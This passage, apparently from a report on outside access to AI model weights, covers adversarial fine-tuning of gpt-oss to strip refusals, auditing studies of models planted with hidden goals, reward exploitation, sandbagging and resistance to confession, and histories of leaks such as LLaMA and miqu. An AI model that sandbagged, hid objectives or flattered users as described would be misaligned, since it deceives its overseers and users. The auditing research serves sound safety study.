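Fine-tuning revealed much less about hacking. The team trained the model on 264 exercises, but its score on a separate professional-level set rose only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model tested scored zero unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not uncover any hidden ability. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, which more training on hacking did little to fix.

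In this trial, full access to the weights produced almost no gain in measured ability. The result was still useful to OpenAI, which needed to know whether an attacker could achieve much with the same method. Ordinary tests could have shown that the model was bad at hacking, but not that it would stay bad after a well-funded attempt to improve it.

The work also cast doubt on one of OpenAI's safeguards. The company had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training. To check the effect, the team removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed model that hadn't had the same reduction, and compared the two. They performed about equally well on biology and on general tasks, so the team detected no substantial effect from the reduction. Refusals would have lowered some scores and made the ordinary versions harder to compare.

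Wallace and colleagues probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over other open models because they didn't fine-tune those models in the same way, which makes their conclusion that it adds little risk more cautious. But they may have underestimated the absolute danger, because their training sets were fairly small and their software tools simple, and an attacker could return to the same weights later with better methods. They also warn that a series of open releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level even if no single release looks like a large step.

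OpenAI's staff already had the weights, so the experiment doesn't show what an outside tester would gain from a copy. It does suggest that an outsider would also need the training software, the data and the computing budget, all of which OpenAI had in-house. For this kind of test, hosted access to the developer's training system could be more useful than a copy of the weights.

Few developers have published such tests. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since reported tests on versions of Inkling that don't refuse requests.

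### Looking for behaviour that a model hides

The tests described so far measure what a model can do. Finding out whether a model conceals a tendency is harder. Researchers study this by planting a behaviour in a model and asking other people, who don't know what it is, to find it.

Anthropic ran an exercise of this kind in 2025, using a model it had trained to exploit flaws in the way it was rewarded and to conceal this objective from questioners. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. That is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to separate the effect of a team's access from that of its skill or luck. The teams only had to study the model and report what they thought was wrong, so Anthropic could run such an exercise without the weights leaving its machines.

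The UK institute and its partners set a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). They gave a team of three or four people the weights of five models. Two of the models deliberately underperformed on certain tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion.

In the first phase, the testers could question the models and read their activations, but they couldn't train them. They spent 160 hours in total and judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and were confident that only one model was fit to deploy, but that model was one of the two sandbaggers.

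Activation readings would have led to somewhat better answers, but the testers didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The readings were hard to interpret and gave false alarms. For example, a model's habit of using double negatives could look like deception.

In the second phase, the testers had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed and became less suspicious of one harmless model. But they also lost confidence in their correct judgement of the other sandbagger, so they ended with only two right out of five. This was partly due to lack of time, as they never trained one of the models. Later analysis found that training on a single correct answer from a test restored both sandbaggers' full performance on that test. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it.

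The exercise is too small to give a reliable success rate, but it shows how little a tester may achieve in one week even with the weights. All the methods would have worked on hosted weights. The advantage of holding the files was that the testers could see every instruction the models received. A tester using a hosted model has to trust that the host is running the right version and hasn't added instructions of its own.

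AuditBench is a much larger trial, and its results are less favourable to white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 altered versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses each time, and succeeded if any was right.

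With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box, and with them it succeeded 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% of the time. These tools used a second model to write many varied prompts and presented them in unusual formats, such as plain text to continue instead of a conversation. When the investigator had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

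The white-box tools read or shifted the models' activations. On the models that were easiest to investigate, they raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On those with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. One tool meant to make models more honest reduced the success rate across all the models to 22.3%. It often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these.

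White-box tools helped in some cases but not others. Some models were biased against AI regulation, and on one version the investigator found this bias in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. It found the bias in 8 attempts with a tool that separates activations into recognisable topics, and in 14 with one that describes activations in words. But with two of the black-box tools, it found the bias in 15. Other models gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and no white-box tool helped to find this. With a black-box tool, the investigator found it in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 on another.

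Sometimes the white-box tools produced the right evidence but the investigator failed to use it. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A human specialist might have followed that clue, so the trial may underestimate what such tools can do. But the trial may also be too easy, because behaviours planted by brief fine-tuning can leave clearer traces than those that emerge in ordinary training.

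AuditBench is good evidence that access to activations doesn't guarantee a better audit. Its investigator couldn't train the models, so it isn't evidence against fine-tuning, which helped most in the experiments by Che and colleagues and by Taylor and colleagues. The successful black-box tools also needed prompt formats that an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. A developer could offer both those formats and the white-box tools while keeping the weights on its own machines.

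### Have outside findings changed releases?

OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in April 2025 because outside evaluators found that the model flattered users and encouraged self-harm. They found these faults after the update was public, and they didn't need access to the weights because both faults were visible in the model's replies. OpenAI could withdraw the update because it still controlled the model.

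Outside work before a release has sometimes changed how a developer tests a model without stopping the release. The reviews of gpt-oss had this effect. The worst-case results, which came mainly from OpenAI's own staff, contributed to the company's decision to publish gpt-oss. Outside findings can also support a release, as Cornell's research on GPT-2 did.

None of these cases shows an outsider with white-box access stopping a release, but it may still happen. A developer that repairs a fault before launch may not mention it, and the public may never hear of a model that its developer cancels. Published reports also tend to describe what testers found without explaining what would have happened without the testing. They are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often testing changes a release.

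A week before launch, changing a filter or adding a warning is much easier than retraining a model. Charnock and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that test results help companies improve their safeguards. A better filter may be enough for a closed model, but the developer of an open-weight model may have to retrain it, delay its release or keep the weights private.

White-box testing could make some faults easier to repair. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testers mostly give a developer examples of bad answers to train against, while testers who trace a fault to a particular part of the model make a more precise fix possible. The experiments described here mostly measured whether testers could find a fault, so they provide little evidence on whether deeper access leads to better repairs.

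## How Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in March 2023

Meta gave researchers LLaMA's weights in early 2023 so they could study problems such as bias, toxic replies and false statements. Meta sent them the files instead of having them work on its own machines. Within about a week, someone had posted the files where anyone could download them.

### A public model with restricted weights

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on 24 February, presented four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta also published a research paper, a summary of the models' limitations and the code for running them. It withheld only the weights from general release, and said it would approve applicants for access case by case, from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories. The licence allowed research but no commercial use. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta was not yet using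 LLaMA in its own products.

Hugo Touvron and colleagues reported in *LLaMA* (2023) that the 13-billion-parameter version of the model beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although GPT-3 was more than ten times its size. This version could run on a single graphics processor, which they hoped would open research on such models to more people. The low hardware requirement also made the weights more useful to anyone who got them without permission.

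According to the instructions in Meta's *LLaMA* repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, applicants requested the weights through a Google form. If Meta approved a request, it emailed the applicant a signed link, a web address containing a code that authorises a download. The applicant pasted the link into a short script that Meta supplied and ran the script to download the weights. After that, Meta relied on the applicant to respect the licence.

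Meta probably approved many people, though the exact number is unclear. The Decoder mentions numerous comments on Reddit that Meta gave access without much questioning. These comments are weak evidence, but one named case is consistent with them. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer who used the anonymous message board 4chan, built a chatbot from LLaMA. He said he had downloaded the weights legitimately, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Any approved applicant could have leaked the weights without breaking into any system.

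### The torrent on 4chan

A user called "llamanon" posted a link to a BitTorrent download in a chatbot thread on 4chan's technology board. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts the post at about 9:45 pm Indian time on Thursday, 2 March. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* date it to Friday, 3 March.

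Time zones don't explain the difference, because 9:45 pm in India was still Thursday morning in New York. Most likely the link appeared on 4chan on Thursday and spread widely on Friday. Or the magazine may have named the wrong time zone, since a post made late Thursday evening in America would have appeared on 3 March in Europe. Either way, the leak came six or seven days after the announcement.

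Accounts of the torrent's contents differ too. Analytics India Magazine says it held the 7-billion and 65-billion-parameter models. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, described a torrent with all four sizes on a download page he posted as shawwn. He had measured the torrent's speed on 4 March, and gave its total size as 235 GB. The four models have about 118 billion parameters in total, which take up 236 GB at two bytes each, so these were the full 16-bit weights. The smallest and largest models alone would have taken up about 144 GB.

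The first torrent may therefore have held two model sizes before someone posted a fuller one, or the magazine may have listed only part of its contents. All four sizes were circulating within about two days.

The files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared them with the version Meta distributed and that they matched.

Someone also proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page through a pull request, a change to a project's files that an outsider suggests and the owner can accept or reject. The submitter recommended the torrent in the title as a way to "save bandwidth" and placed the link beside Meta's application form, apparently to mock the application process. A second pull request offered a torrent with a different set of the weights.

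The leaker had also left a working download link in the torrent, apparently the one Meta had sent them. In an interview transcript he published as shawwn, Presser says he started the torrent download, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and found the link while looking through the files that had already arrived. He used it to download the weights from Meta's servers within about half an hour, then told his followers on Twitter.

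Meta disabled the link within two hours, but by then Presser and others had the files. Presser spent the next 90 minutes copying them to a storage service that didn't charge for downloads, and changed his script to fetch them from there. He assumed that thousands of people used the script.

Presser didn't think the leaker worked for Meta, because Meta sent such links to approved applicants. Meta could have used the link to find out which applicant leaked the weights, but it is unclear whether the company ever identified the person.

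### Meta's response

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement printed in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it said some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. It refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would not give up its open research practices, and the company kept sharing LLaMA with approved researchers.

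At the same time, Meta tried to remove the copies that were easiest to find. Its first takedown requests were for pages on Hugging Face. Vice attributed one of the resulting notices to GitHub, but it probably came from Hugging Face, because osanseviero, a member of Hugging Face's staff, posted the same wording in *Legal issue(s)*. Hugging Face asked both Meta and the uploader to explain themselves publicly, and later complied with the takedown requests.

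Meta's next target was Presser's GitHub repository, which contained a script for downloading the weights from elsewhere but not the weights themselves. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which a contractor sent to GitHub on 20 March, claimed that the repository infringed Meta's copyright. The contractor alleged that all or most of the copies other users had made also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

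Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising Business Insider's reporting, says that the user filed a counter-notice and that GitHub restored the material. Meta appears to have taken no further legal action, so no court decided in this case whether copyright covers weights.

The takedowns probably made the weights harder to find for people who were only curious, but they could not stop the torrents, and some users prepared for takedowns. In *Could someone put this file in a torrent, please?*, edmundronald asked for a torrent of Vicuna, a chatbot model derived from LLaMA, and another user replied that one already existed. One reason given in the discussion for wanting a torrent was that Meta might have the model taken down.

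### From data centres to laptops

Meta's example code split the largest model across eight graphics processors. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own the hardware to run that version. She expected computing needs to be the main limit on the use of LLaMA.

That limit weakened quickly, mainly because of quantisation. Quantised to 8 bits, the largest model fits on one A100, a data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory. A user reported running it that way by 5 March. Five days later, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which let people run quantised versions on ordinary computers. The table compares Meta's example code with what users managed during March, according to Analytics India Magazine, *Runaway LLaMA* and Presser's page.

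| Model | Processors in Meta's example code | What users ran it on |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1 | A gaming graphics card, or a desktop computer's main processor at several words per second |
| 13 billion parameters | 2 | A MacBook Pro laptop with 64 GB of memory |
| 65 billion parameters | 8 | One A100, rented for about $1.50 an hour |

Biderman was still right about the largest model, since very few people have an A100 at home. The versions that spread to home computers were the smaller ones.

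Early users often found LLaMA's writing poor. Presser blamed the settings in Meta's sample code, which made the choice of words too random and did nothing to discourage repetition. He changed the settings and thought the results were close to GPT-3's. He based this on examples he had tried, such as questions about Star Trek, not on a controlled comparison.

LLaMA was also awkward to use because it only continued a piece of text. Presser explained that a user who wanted to learn about relativity had to write the beginning of an explanation for the model to finish, instead of asking a question. Fine-tuning could fix this at modest cost. In March, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they had trained to follow instructions using 52,000 examples generated by GPT-3. They held back Alpaca's weights while they talked to Meta about releasing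 them.

Others did not wait. On 29 March, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) described GPT4All, a similar chatbot whose makers had used 800,000 examples from a newer OpenAI model. Anyone could download it as a 3.9 GB file, about a sixtieth the size of the torrent, and run it on a home computer. Three weeks earlier, Presser had expected people to have something like ChatGPT on their own machines within two years. GPT4All was probably much weaker than ChatGPT, but it arrived far sooner than he had predicted.

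Developers also built on the derivatives. Willison noted that by 19 April another team had combined Vicuna with a vision model to make LLaVA, which could answer questions about pictures.

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, according to the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023). In its instructions for *Llama 2*, Meta offered the weights to individuals, researchers and businesses of all sizes. Users still had to accept a licence and wait for an emailed link. Meta set the links to expire after 24 hours and a certain number of downloads, which made it harder to reuse somebody else's link as Presser had done. People could still pass on the files, but few had much reason to when copies were so easy to get.

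### What approved access would have produced anyway

The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in June 2023 that researchers and programmers immediately began to modify and improve LLaMA after the leak (post forwarded in part to a mailing list by Clarke, 2023, in *RFC*). They did, but many of them could have used approved copies, so the leak did not necessarily cause all of that work.

Alpaca probably did not depend on the leak. Its developers were academic researchers, a group Meta had invited to apply, and they were in discussions with the company. Ortega said his chatbot did not depend on the leak either.

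It is less clear that programs such as llama.cpp depended on the leak. Their developers needed weights to test with, but the programs contained none of Meta's files. Justine Tunney (2023), who helped make llama.cpp load models faster, told new users in April to request access from Meta. By the end of March, the software library behind llama.cpp also supported Cerebras-GPT, a set of models with a permissive licence. The software could therefore have developed without the leak, though perhaps more slowly and for fewer users.

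The leak gave LLaMA to people whom Meta had not approved. Presser worked independently and didn't obviously fit Meta's criteria, yet he had the weights within half an hour of finding the link. Torrent users didn't have to wait for approval or agree to the licence. The people keenest to run a model at home were often hobbyists like him, so the leak probably sped up efforts to run it on home computers especially, though no available measurement shows by how much.

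If Meta would have released Llama 2 in July anyway, the leak gave the public access to models of this kind about four and a half months early. There is some reason to think it would have, since Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on the day of LLaMA's announcement that the company was committed to open research. But going from approving individual researchers to admitting businesses of all sizes was a large change. The leak may have encouraged it by revealing how many people wanted the model, or by making further restrictions seem pointless, but the timing alone doesn't show whether it did.

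The leak also put people who followed the rules at a disadvantage. Chris Meserole, who worked on AI policy at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA* makes a similar point about researchers, citing Stanford's decision to withhold Alpaca's weights. The disadvantage largely disappeared with Llama 2.

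### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and senior minority member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. They argued that Meta should have known the weights would spread, because so little protected them. They accepted that open models let more people find faults and could keep a few companies from dominating AI. Their main complaint was that Meta did not appear to have meaningfully assessed the risk before giving out the weights.

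The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to stop them from passing on the files. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering LLaMA through an API or in a restricted environment on its own machines. Hosted access would have prevented this leak, but Meta would have had to build the system and pay for the computing.

Critics also said Meta had done little to make LLaMA refuse harmful requests. ChatGPT declined to write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, but LLaMA wrote it. However, Meta had released LLaMA as a raw model for researchers to build on. Training it to refuse would have given limited protection once the weights had leaked, because fine-tuning can remove refusals.

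The senators asked for answers by 15 June. It is unclear whether Meta replied. Six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 on much less restrictive terms.

### Predictions and documented harm

Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, responded to the leak by telling people to prepare for "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that developers did not fully know what their models could do, so each widely distributed model gave people another chance to discover a dangerous ability in it. He also expected more such releases. Biderman worried that the leak would damage trust between companies and academics and make companies less willing to share models.

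Others thought the danger was exaggerated. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use of language models, yet there seemed to be no documented cases. They did not count cheating by students or websites full of AI-written spam, which they did not consider malicious. Presser compared LLaMA with GPT-2, which people had also called dangerous but which, in his view, had caused no widespread harm. He expected LLaMA's benefits to exceed its harms by at least ten to one, but did not explain how he arrived at that ratio.

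The documented misuse from the first few months was fairly mild. People used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, an example the senators cited. Users got Ortega's chatbot, nicknamed BasedGPT, to produce hate speech, but Ortega said he had downloaded the weights legitimately, in which case this did not result from the leak. The senators also mentioned that Stanford had taken down its public demonstration of Alpaca after it gave false and troubling answers, though that was a fault in a research demonstration rather than misuse by someone with a leaked copy.

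The senators' most serious examples involved other systems. They cited the use of ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware, phishing, financial fraud and obscene material involving children. They also cited pornographic fakes of real people made with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. For LLaMA, they mostly described harms they expected.

The short list of cases is only weak evidence that the leak was harmless. Someone who runs a model at home leaves no records with the developer, and the victim of a fraudulent email usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one. Ladish may have been right about spam even if no one could trace it to LLaMA. Still, the additional harm was probably small, because criminals could already use ChatGPT, which was easier to operate and wrote better, while LLaMA took some technical skill to set up.

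Clark was right that more powerful open models would follow. Biderman's fear did not come true at Meta, which shared its next model more widely. The leak may have made other companies more cautious, though. Its benefits are hard to measure, because researchers with approved copies would have done some of the same work.

When Presser posted his download script, he wrote that giving everyone a model might become dangerous within ten years, but that LLaMA had not reached that point.

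## The miqu leak and leaks shortly before release

Nearly eleven months after LLaMA reached 4chan, users there found a link to a strong language model that no company had announced. The files came from a Mistral customer. Other leaks involved models that their developers were about to publish, some within days.

### An upload without a developer's name

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b. VentureBeat reports that an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to the files on 4chan that day.

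People soon suspected Mistral, partly because of the name. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered publicly whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised". But the name also resembles Miku, a Japanese virtual singer, and someone later added a video file called miku.mp4 to the model's page.

The technical clues were only suggestive too. The model's prompt format placed users' requests between the same markers that Mistral's models used, but Meta's Llama 2 chat models used nearly the same ones. According to its description, miqudev's model could take in about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Mistral's Mixtral had the same limit, while Llama 2 could handle only about 4,000. Anyone with enough computing power could have extended Llama 2's limit, but the markers and the 32,000-token limit together fitted Mistral well.

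Some people thought Mistral had leaked the model on purpose, because the company had released Mixtral only weeks earlier by posting a torrent link with no explanation.

### Mistral's explanation

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, ended most of the speculation on 31 January, in a post that TechBriefly (2024) reproduces. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking a quantised and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had "distributed quite openly".

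Mensch also said that Mistral had retrained Llama 2 instead of training a model from scratch because it wanted to offer something to a few selected customers quickly. It started as soon as it had access to its full set of computers, and finished the main training in late September 2023, on the day it released Mistral 7B, its first public model. The model was therefore about four months old when it leaked.

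Later research supports the part of this account that concerns Llama 2. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test of whether two models' weights are more alike than separate training would explain. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a score very close to 0 is strong evidence that the models are related. Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same design as Llama 2 70B, scored 0.571 against it. A converted copy of miqu scored about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ against the same model, roughly the smallest number that computers can store in their usual format.

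The test can't show who retrained Llama 2 or who leaked the result. The public has only Mensch's word on both points, but he had little reason to invent a leak by his own customer. His post named neither the customer nor the employee, and he did not explain how Mistral had traced the copy. The watermark, a hidden mark in the weights, may have helped.

Mensch also left open whether miqu was an early version of Mistral Medium, the company's strongest model at the time, which was available only through its API. Many users believed it was, and they may have been right, since Mistral had made both models for customers. But similar test scores are weak evidence that two models share an origin.

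### Quantised files only

Miqu Dev posted the model in three sizes but never added the 16-bit weights, though users repeatedly asked for them. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, one user claimed that Mistral had given its partners only a quantised version. Another guessed that Miqu Dev had no 16-bit files to post. Neither offered proof, but either explanation would account for the missing 16-bit weights.

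The three files average about 3.0, 4.8 and 5.7 bits per weight. The largest file stores most weights in the 5-bit format, which allows 32 evenly spaced values within each small block of weights. Rounding to the nearest value changes a weight by at most about 1.6% of the block's range. A 2-bit format allows only four values, so rounding can change a weight by up to about 17% of the range.

The precision lost in rounding cannot be recovered. A user called 152334H converted the 5-bit version back to 16 bits, as *miqu-1-70b-sf*, so that people could use it with ordinary research software. The conversion increased the files from 48.8 GB to roughly 138 GB, but each weight kept its rounded value.

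The rounded weights were still good enough to fine-tune. The maker of a fine-tuned version on Hugging Face reported a score of 84.89 on EQ-Bench, a test of how well a model judges people's emotions in a dialogue. Miqu had scored about 83.5. A difference that small may mean little, especially since the higher score is self-reported, but it shows that further training didn't ruin the converted model.

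Others enlarged the model without training it. wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF* describes stacking three overlapping runs of 40 layers from the 80-layer model to make one of 120 layers. Two other people then quantised the result again. By then the weights had gone from a few bits each to 16 bits and back, passing through several people's hands.

152334H had added a licence called "NOMERGE", whose name suggests it was meant to prevent this sort of combination. wolfram thought that nobody owns the copyright in machine-produced weights, so nobody can restrict their use.

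If Mistral did send its customers only quantised files, the precaution kept the original weights out of circulation. wolfram's page still listed the original as unreleased in August 2026. But quantising did little to limit what people could do with the model, and it made the leaked model easier to use because the files were already small enough for a well-equipped home computer. One commenter ran the model on a rented server with no graphics processor, costing $30 a month, and said it answered short requests in under a minute.

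### How good the model was

In early tests by users, miqu matched or beat Mixtral on most benchmarks and beat Mistral Medium on some, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. On one benchmark, it was second only to GPT-4, then widely regarded as the strongest model in the world.

Featherless AI's *miqu-1-70b-sf* gives fuller results for the converted version. It averaged 76.59 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a standard set of tests that Hugging Face ran for open models. It scored 75.49 on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from dozens of school and university subjects, and 67.70 on GSM8k, a set of school maths word problems. These scores include the effect of any damage from quantisation, so they don't show how much better the original was.

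VentureBeat suggested that an open model comparable to GPT-4 might arrive soon and that it would put heavy pressure on OpenAI's prices. The evidence from miqu was thin, because its most striking result came from EQ-Bench, which tests emotional understanding. A model can do well on that and still be far behind in programming or mathematics.

The leak probably added little danger, because anyone could already download Mixtral, which was nearly as good. It more likely hurt Mistral commercially, because the company charged for access to Mistral Medium and people could now run something comparable for the price of a server.

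### Why it stayed online

Meta had responded to the LLaMA leak with takedown requests. Mensch instead proposed an edit to the description on the leaked model's page, commenting that the uploader "might consider attribution". The page's history shows that miqudev accepted the edit.

A user asked Hugging Face to remove the files, arguing in the site's *Ethical issue(s)* that leaving them up would be unfair to Mistral and discourage other companies from sharing models. Others replied that Hugging Face should ask Mistral first, since the company didn't seem to mind. At least two people said they would upload the model again or share it as a torrent if it was removed.

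The files were still on Hugging Face in April 2025. Hugging Face had removed LLaMA files when Meta asked, and would probably have done the same for Mistral. Mistral did not publicly explain why it left the files up, but it had little to gain from a takedown because people already had copies, the model was old, and Mensch had used his post to hint at a better one. Commenters praised Mistral for its relaxed response, and several called the leak good publicity.

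One commenter in the discussion, angry at people who were demanding the 16-bit weights as well, pointed out that this was an early-access model and might have serious faults that nobody outside Mistral knew about. This was a fair criticism of the celebrations, because Mistral had prepared the model for a few customers and the users passing it around had no way of knowing what tests it had been through. Mistral's friendly response would have been much harder to defend if the model had been more dangerous.

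### Llama 3.1 405B, one day early

A link to the weights of Llama 3.1 405B appeared on 4chan on 22 July 2024, the day before Meta released the model. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reports that the files had been "accidentally" left in a Hugging Face repository (a folder for a project's files). The quotation marks are the newsletter's own and suggest some doubt that it was an accident. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* adds that the owner had apparently not made the repository private in time. It is unclear whether the owner was Meta or a partner preparing for the launch.

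GenAI360 gives the total size of the files as almost 820 GB, while NewBeeNLP gives 763.84 GB. Software often reports sizes in gibibytes, which are about 7% larger than gigabytes, but labels them "GB". Since 763.84 gibibytes equals 820.2 gigabytes, both figures probably describe the same files. The total is close to the 810 GB expected at 16 bits, so these were almost certainly the full weights.

A one-day head start gives little advantage with files this large. On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, the download would take about 18 hours, so someone who started a day early would finish a few hours before everyone else could begin. They would also need expensive hardware to run the model. The people best able to use the leak had fast connections and data centres, and few of them had any reason to download the model before its release.

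The leak set off premature comparisons. GenAI360 reported that the model beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet on more than 90% of benchmarks, while NewBeeNLP described mixed results. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* now gives the model 128 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, level with GPT-4o and two points below the Claude model of the time, so GenAI360's figure was much too flattering. The model still ranked third of the 67 that Epoch AI tracked at its release, making it the strongest in this group of leaks relative to its time.

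### The gpt-oss repositories

A similar slip exposed OpenAI's open-weight models about four days before their release on 5 August 2025. Daws (2025), in *Leak suggests OpenAIs open-source AI model release is imminent*, reported on 1 August that repositories with "gpt-oss" in their names had appeared on Hugging Face and then disappeared. A fuller copy of the article on TAO Daily gives two of the names, yofo-deepcurrent/gpt-oss-120b and yofo-wildflower/gpt-oss-20b. The accounts that owned the repositories included OpenAI staff.

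At least one file leaked. It was a configuration file, which describes a model's structure so that software can load it. It contained none of the weights, but it showed how many experts the larger model had and how many it used at a time. OpenAI confirmed both numbers when it released the model.

It is harder to establish whether anyone downloaded the weights. In a Hacker News thread about the find, which frontpage has a copy of, one programmer read a size of about 65 GB off a screenshot of the repository. The copy of the released model in the-qa-company's *gpt-oss-120b* is about the same size, at 65.3 GB. The repository therefore probably held a complete set of weights, though a matching size doesn't prove that they were the final ones.

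At one gigabit per second, 65 GB takes about nine minutes to download. Published accounts don't give the exact length of time the files were visible. Nobody in the Hacker News thread claimed to have them, and one person asked where to get them now that Hugging Face no longer had them. OpenAI's launch announcement includes an example where a user tells gpt-oss that "some details about you have leaked" and asks it to find out how many experts it has. OpenAI doesn't mention leaked weights in the announcement.

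On this evidence, gpt-oss was a confirmed leak of technical details and a possible leak of weights. Someone could have quietly taken a copy, but after four days nobody would have had a reason to announce it or look for it. Some commenters suspected OpenAI of exposing the repositories deliberately to attract attention. A mistake is at least as plausible, since a company that plans to publish on Hugging Face has to upload the files beforehand, and one wrong setting can make them public.

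Even a small difference in when a leak happens can matter. If the weights had leaked in July, while OpenAI was still running the extra safety tests, the company could have lost its chance to cancel the release. By 1 August it was presumably close to a final decision, so a leak would have limited its options much less.

### Image models and WizardLM-2

Some image generators have leaked after researchers received them but before their public release. In August 2022, the British company Stability AI shared the weights of Stable Diffusion with researchers shortly before publishing them on the 22nd, and copies reportedly reached 4chan before the public release. In June 2023, the company offered researchers a later model, SDXL 0.9, under a restrictive licence. Copies reportedly circulated in early July, about three weeks before Stability AI publicly released version 1.0.

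Those three weeks are long enough for a developer to change a model substantially. Stability AI released a newer version of SDXL than the one that leaked, so the leak gave people a model that the company had not intended for general use, although it was close to the one it soon released.

Microsoft lost control of WizardLM-2, a family of language models, without an outsider leaking them. Its researchers published the weights in April 2024 and withdrew them soon afterwards, explaining that they had missed a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the files put copies back online.

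WizardLM-2's developer published the weights itself, so the release was not a leak, but the result was much the same as if an outside tester had leaked them during testing. A company that worries about its partners' security also needs to prevent its own staff from publishing a model before the last check is complete.

### Who leaked what

The table leaves out WizardLM-2 and includes gpt-oss as a doubtful case. "Holder" means whoever had the copy that leaked, as far as anyone has established.

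| Model and date | Holder | Route | Time before planned release | Form of the files | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Probably someone with research access | 4chan, reportedly | Days or weeks | Weights; precision unclear | Released the model on 22 August |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Apparently an approved applicant | Torrent link on 4chan | No public release planned | Full 16-bit weights | Takedown requests; continued research access |
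| SDXL 0.9, July 2023 | Probably someone with research access | Shared online, reportedly | About 3 weeks before version 1.0 | Weights; precision unclear | Released version 1.0 |
| miqu, January 2024 | Employee of an early-access customer | Hugging Face, then 4chan | No public release planned | Quantised weights in three sizes | Confirmed the leak; asked for attribution |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Not established | Hugging Face repository, then 4chan | 1 day | Probably full 16-bit weights | Released the model on schedule |
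| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Accounts that included OpenAI staff | Hugging Face repositories, briefly visible | About 4 days | Configuration file; weights possibly exposed | Repositories deleted; model released |

None of these leaks is known to have come from a contracted safety tester or a government institute. The clearest case, miqu, came from a customer. The LLaMA leak is more borderline, because an approved applicant who studied the model's faults would have been a safety tester in a loose sense. But nobody has publicly identified the leaker or what they wanted the model for.

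This is weaker evidence of testers' reliability than it seems. Safety testers have mostly worked through an API, so they usually had no files to leak. Customers and researchers had copies much more often. A fair comparison would require knowing how many copies each group held and for how long, and developers don't publish those numbers. The four academic groups that held GPT-2 in 2019 without a known leak are an encouraging but very small sample.

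The table also omits leaks that stayed private, because all of its entries became known when someone posted the files publicly or noticed them on a public site. If an employee gives a copy to a friend or sells it to a competitor, nothing appears in public, and a developer that finds out has good reasons to keep quiet. Leaks just before a release are especially easy to miss, because within a few days a stolen copy may look exactly like a legitimate one.

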